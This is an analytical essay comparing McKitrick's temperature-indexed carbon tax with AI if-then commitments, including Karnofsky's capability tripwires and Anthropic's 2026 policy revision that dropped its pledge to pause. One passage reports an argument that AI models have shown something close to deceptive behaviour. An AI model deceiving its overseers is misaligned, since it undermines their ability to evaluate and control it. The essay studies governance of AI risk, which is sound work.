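If the sceptic and a scientist who expected the fastest warming had to fix the 2047 tax in advance, the sceptic would want about $11 and the scientist about $100. The sceptic would consider a compromise of $50 wasteful, and the scientist would consider it far too low. Under McKitrick's rule neither has to concede anything, because each expects the rule to produce the right tax. People who expected the planet to cool could expect a tax of zero. McKitrick said openly that he thought zero was the ideal rate and that he expected the rule to lead there. A writer in National Review who usually opposes new taxes fully supported the plan.

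Exxon's own projections averaged 0.20 degrees of surface warming per decade. McKitrick assumes that the tropical troposphere warms about twice as fast as the surface, so under his rule an executive who trusted those projections should have expected the tax to rise by about $8 per decade. An executive who believed the models were unreliable would have had much less reason to fear the tax. Accepting the deal would therefore have been good evidence of honest doubt, but refusing it would not have proved bad faith, since a company can oppose any tax on its product.

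### Objections to the temperature rule

The rule settles only the disagreement about how fast the planet will warm. The multiplier of 20 depends on a judgement about how much harm each degree does. McKitrick chose it so that the tax would start near the median damage estimate in a 2005 survey of published studies. The economists' answers in Pindyck's survey implied a cost of $174 per tonne. Starting the tax there would require a multiplier of about 740, and temperature measurements can't show which multiplier is right.

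The offer also requires a larger concession from one side than the other. McKitrick restated the plan in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*, a 2013 paper for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, which campaigns against many climate policies. He proposed a starting rate of about $10 and insisted that the tax replace all other regulation of carbon emissions. A worried scientist would therefore give up existing rules at once in exchange for a tax that might be high decades later. The economist David Henderson wrote in the foreword that no government showed any sign of relying on a single carbon tax.

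Irreversible damage is a more basic problem. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit while the tax is low will stay in the air for centuries, even if the tax later rises. McKitrick argues in reply that the tropical troposphere gives early warning, and that investors consider the tax over the whole life of a project. Someone planning a power station in 2007 would have to think about the rate in 2047.

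The second reply is a good one if investors forecast well. An investor who shares the sceptic's view will expect a tax of $11 in 2047 and may build a coal plant. If the fastest projection turns out to be right, the owner will lose a great deal of money, but only after the plant has run for decades. McKitrick likes a colleague's suggestion of a market in which firms could fix their future tax up to 30 years ahead. Its prices would show what well-informed traders expected, but pooling their judgements would not remove an error that most of them shared. McKitrick accepts that strict policy would have to wait for actual warming and considers that prudent because deep cuts are expensive, but waiting is imprudent if an ice sheet can pass a point of no return while the tax is still low.

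People could also fight over the measurement. The first year's tax would have been $3.60 using the Alabama figure alone and $5.80 using the other team's. Averaging the two resolves that dispute only until one team revises its method. A correction of 0.1 degrees by a single team would change the tax by $1 a tonne, or $5 billion a year in a country that emits 5 billion tonnes. Scientists who had worked in relative obscurity would face lobbying over every adjustment. Even the unit could cause a dispute. The tax in McKitrick's 2007 paper is per tonne of carbon equivalent, while the version that National Review quotes is per tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the second version is nearly four times as high.

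Finally, a later government can change the rule. Pressure to change it would be greatest when the tax was rising fastest, which is also when the rule would matter most. If investors see a 60 percent chance that politicians will abolish the tax before 2047, a forecast of $101 becomes an expected cost of about $40, and the coal plant looks attractive again. McKitrick and Lee (2017), in *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule*, studied how such a tax could win a majority. But winning one vote does not bind the voters of 2047, some of whom will have found that their side's forecast was wrong.

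### If-then commitments for AI

AI developers have tried a similar kind of agreement, called an if-then commitment, which depends on a test of the technology instead of a thermometer reading. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

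Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to give a malicious person enough help to have a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can give such advice, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting that advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

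An executive and a researcher who disagree about timing can both accept this promise. Suppose the safeguards cost $500 million and the tests cost $5 million. An executive who sees a 2 percent chance that the next model will reach the tripwire faces an expected cost of $15 million. A researcher who puts the chance at 70 percent expects the safeguards to be in place soon. Unlike McKitrick's tax, the promise takes effect before anyone is harmed, provided the tests work.

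Testing is difficult, however. The ideal experiment would test whether novices could build a weapon with an AI adviser, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen, but such studies are slow and expensive. Most developers therefore relied on simpler tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but if it passes, the developer still doesn't know whether it is.

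Karnofsky thought voluntary promises could serve as prototypes for regulation, though he did not expect them to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its promises if a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

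The promise worked for a time. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 the company activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for more capable models. It could manage these on its own, so it had not yet faced a case in which keeping the promise would do it serious harm.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped the pledge to pause. The company gave several reasons:

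- A company that stopped alone would let developers with weaker protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".
- The tests had not settled whether models were dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, and by the time a long laboratory study ended, more powerful models were available. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and thinks its own uncertainty made a weak case for action by others.
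- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had done little about AI safety.
- One company could not provide some of the safeguards needed for future models. The research institute RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. According to Anthropic's record of changes (2026), the company determined on 10 February that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. The determination may have been right,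 but the episode shows the weakness of letting the party that would face the safeguards or pause also run the test.

Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay, but they now depend on what rivals do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as the lead lasts |
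| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Close rivals have weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

A promise to act only if rivals do the same removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but it doesn't get anyone to go first. Suppose two companies each promised to adopt strong safeguards if the other did. They could keep their promises whether both adopted the safeguards or neither did.

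Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic abandoned commitments, and in a second post he writes that many people had relied on them in making important decisions. He adds that the company can rewrite the new policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust". Anthropic had revised it three times by the end of May. In one revision, the company stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in another it gave an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to request outside reviews.

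Williams and Freund were less critical. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and its earlier policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. They think it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not honour, and they welcome the regular risk reports that version 3.0 introduced. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying a release will not have the same effect. Their worry that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments seems reasonable, since many had copied Anthropic's policy.

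*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further and argues that companies should already have stopped. It contends that triggers written in 2020 would have included deceptive behaviour by AI, and that models have since shown something close to it. This argument may reflect hindsight bias, because its triggers come from someone who knows what happened next. But it illustrates why parties need to write triggers down early, before they get used to what they once feared.

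Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary moves towards the law he wants. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors may punish a pause less than executives fear. However, rivals cannot rely on a voluntary pause as they could on a binding one, because the company can end it at any time.

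### Agreeing on the act but not the reasons

Parties can also avoid bets and tests if they favour the same action for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement in 1995. In one of his examples, some people support protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, some because they value stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can pass a law together without deciding who is right. The EPA and DuPont did much the same when the EPA wanted to protect the ozone layer and DuPont also wanted its European competitors to face the same limits.

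Such an agreement can start immediately, without waiting for a way to measure the risk. But it covers only cases where the parties' different reasons support the same action, and it gives them little guidance when circumstances change. If-then commitments partly fit Sunstein's description, since Karnofsky wrote that companies could adopt them without agreeing that major AI risks were imminent. People later found that they had understood these commitments differently. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant said that his writing on the subject had always been about influencing government policy and had generally mentioned escape clauses. Another replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way to say that a company would delay only if others did. Both readings supported the same policy as long as nobody had to pause.

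### The test, the trigger and the penalty

McKitrick's tax and the AI pledges work only if every party accepts the test, the trigger comes before the harm, and there is a penalty for breaking the promise. The first two conditions are hard to meet together because early signs of danger are usually less reliable than late ones.

Suppose that one new AI model in ten is dangerous. An early test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models but also 30 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it flags 9 dangerous ones and 27 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 25 percent chance of being dangerous. A later test that flags the same share of dangerous models but only 5 percent of safe ones raises this to 67 percent, but by then the developer may have released the model. Parties who want an early trigger must therefore agree in advance to act on alarms that will mostly be false. Without that agreement,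 the party that has to pay will ask for more research, as TEPCO did.

Some harms have no suitable trigger. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents. Several of the risks that scientists found missing from the Forum's list, such as the erosion of trust, seem to build up this way.

The penalty for breaking a promise has to exceed what a company gains by breaking it. In the earlier example of four AI companies, slowing down alone left a company $25 billion worse off, so the penalty would have to be more than $25 billion. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that the original policies relied on a weaker penalty, the embarrassment of falling short. Embarrassment helped while the safeguards were affordable, but it did not stop Anthropic from dropping the pledge. Any damage to the company's reputation did not keep investors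 away from its stock market listing nine months later.

Parties are most likely to accept a serious penalty while each believes it will never have to pay. A sceptic who expects no warming should not mind a heavy fine for leaving McKitrick's scheme, and an executive who thinks dangerous AI is decades away should not mind depositing money that the company forfeits if it ignores a tripwire. Once the temperature has risen or a model has failed its test, one side knows it will have to pay if it breaks the agreement, so it has a strong reason to renegotiate. The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews let governments tighten its limits as the evidence came in, but its trade bans were in the treaty when they signed it.
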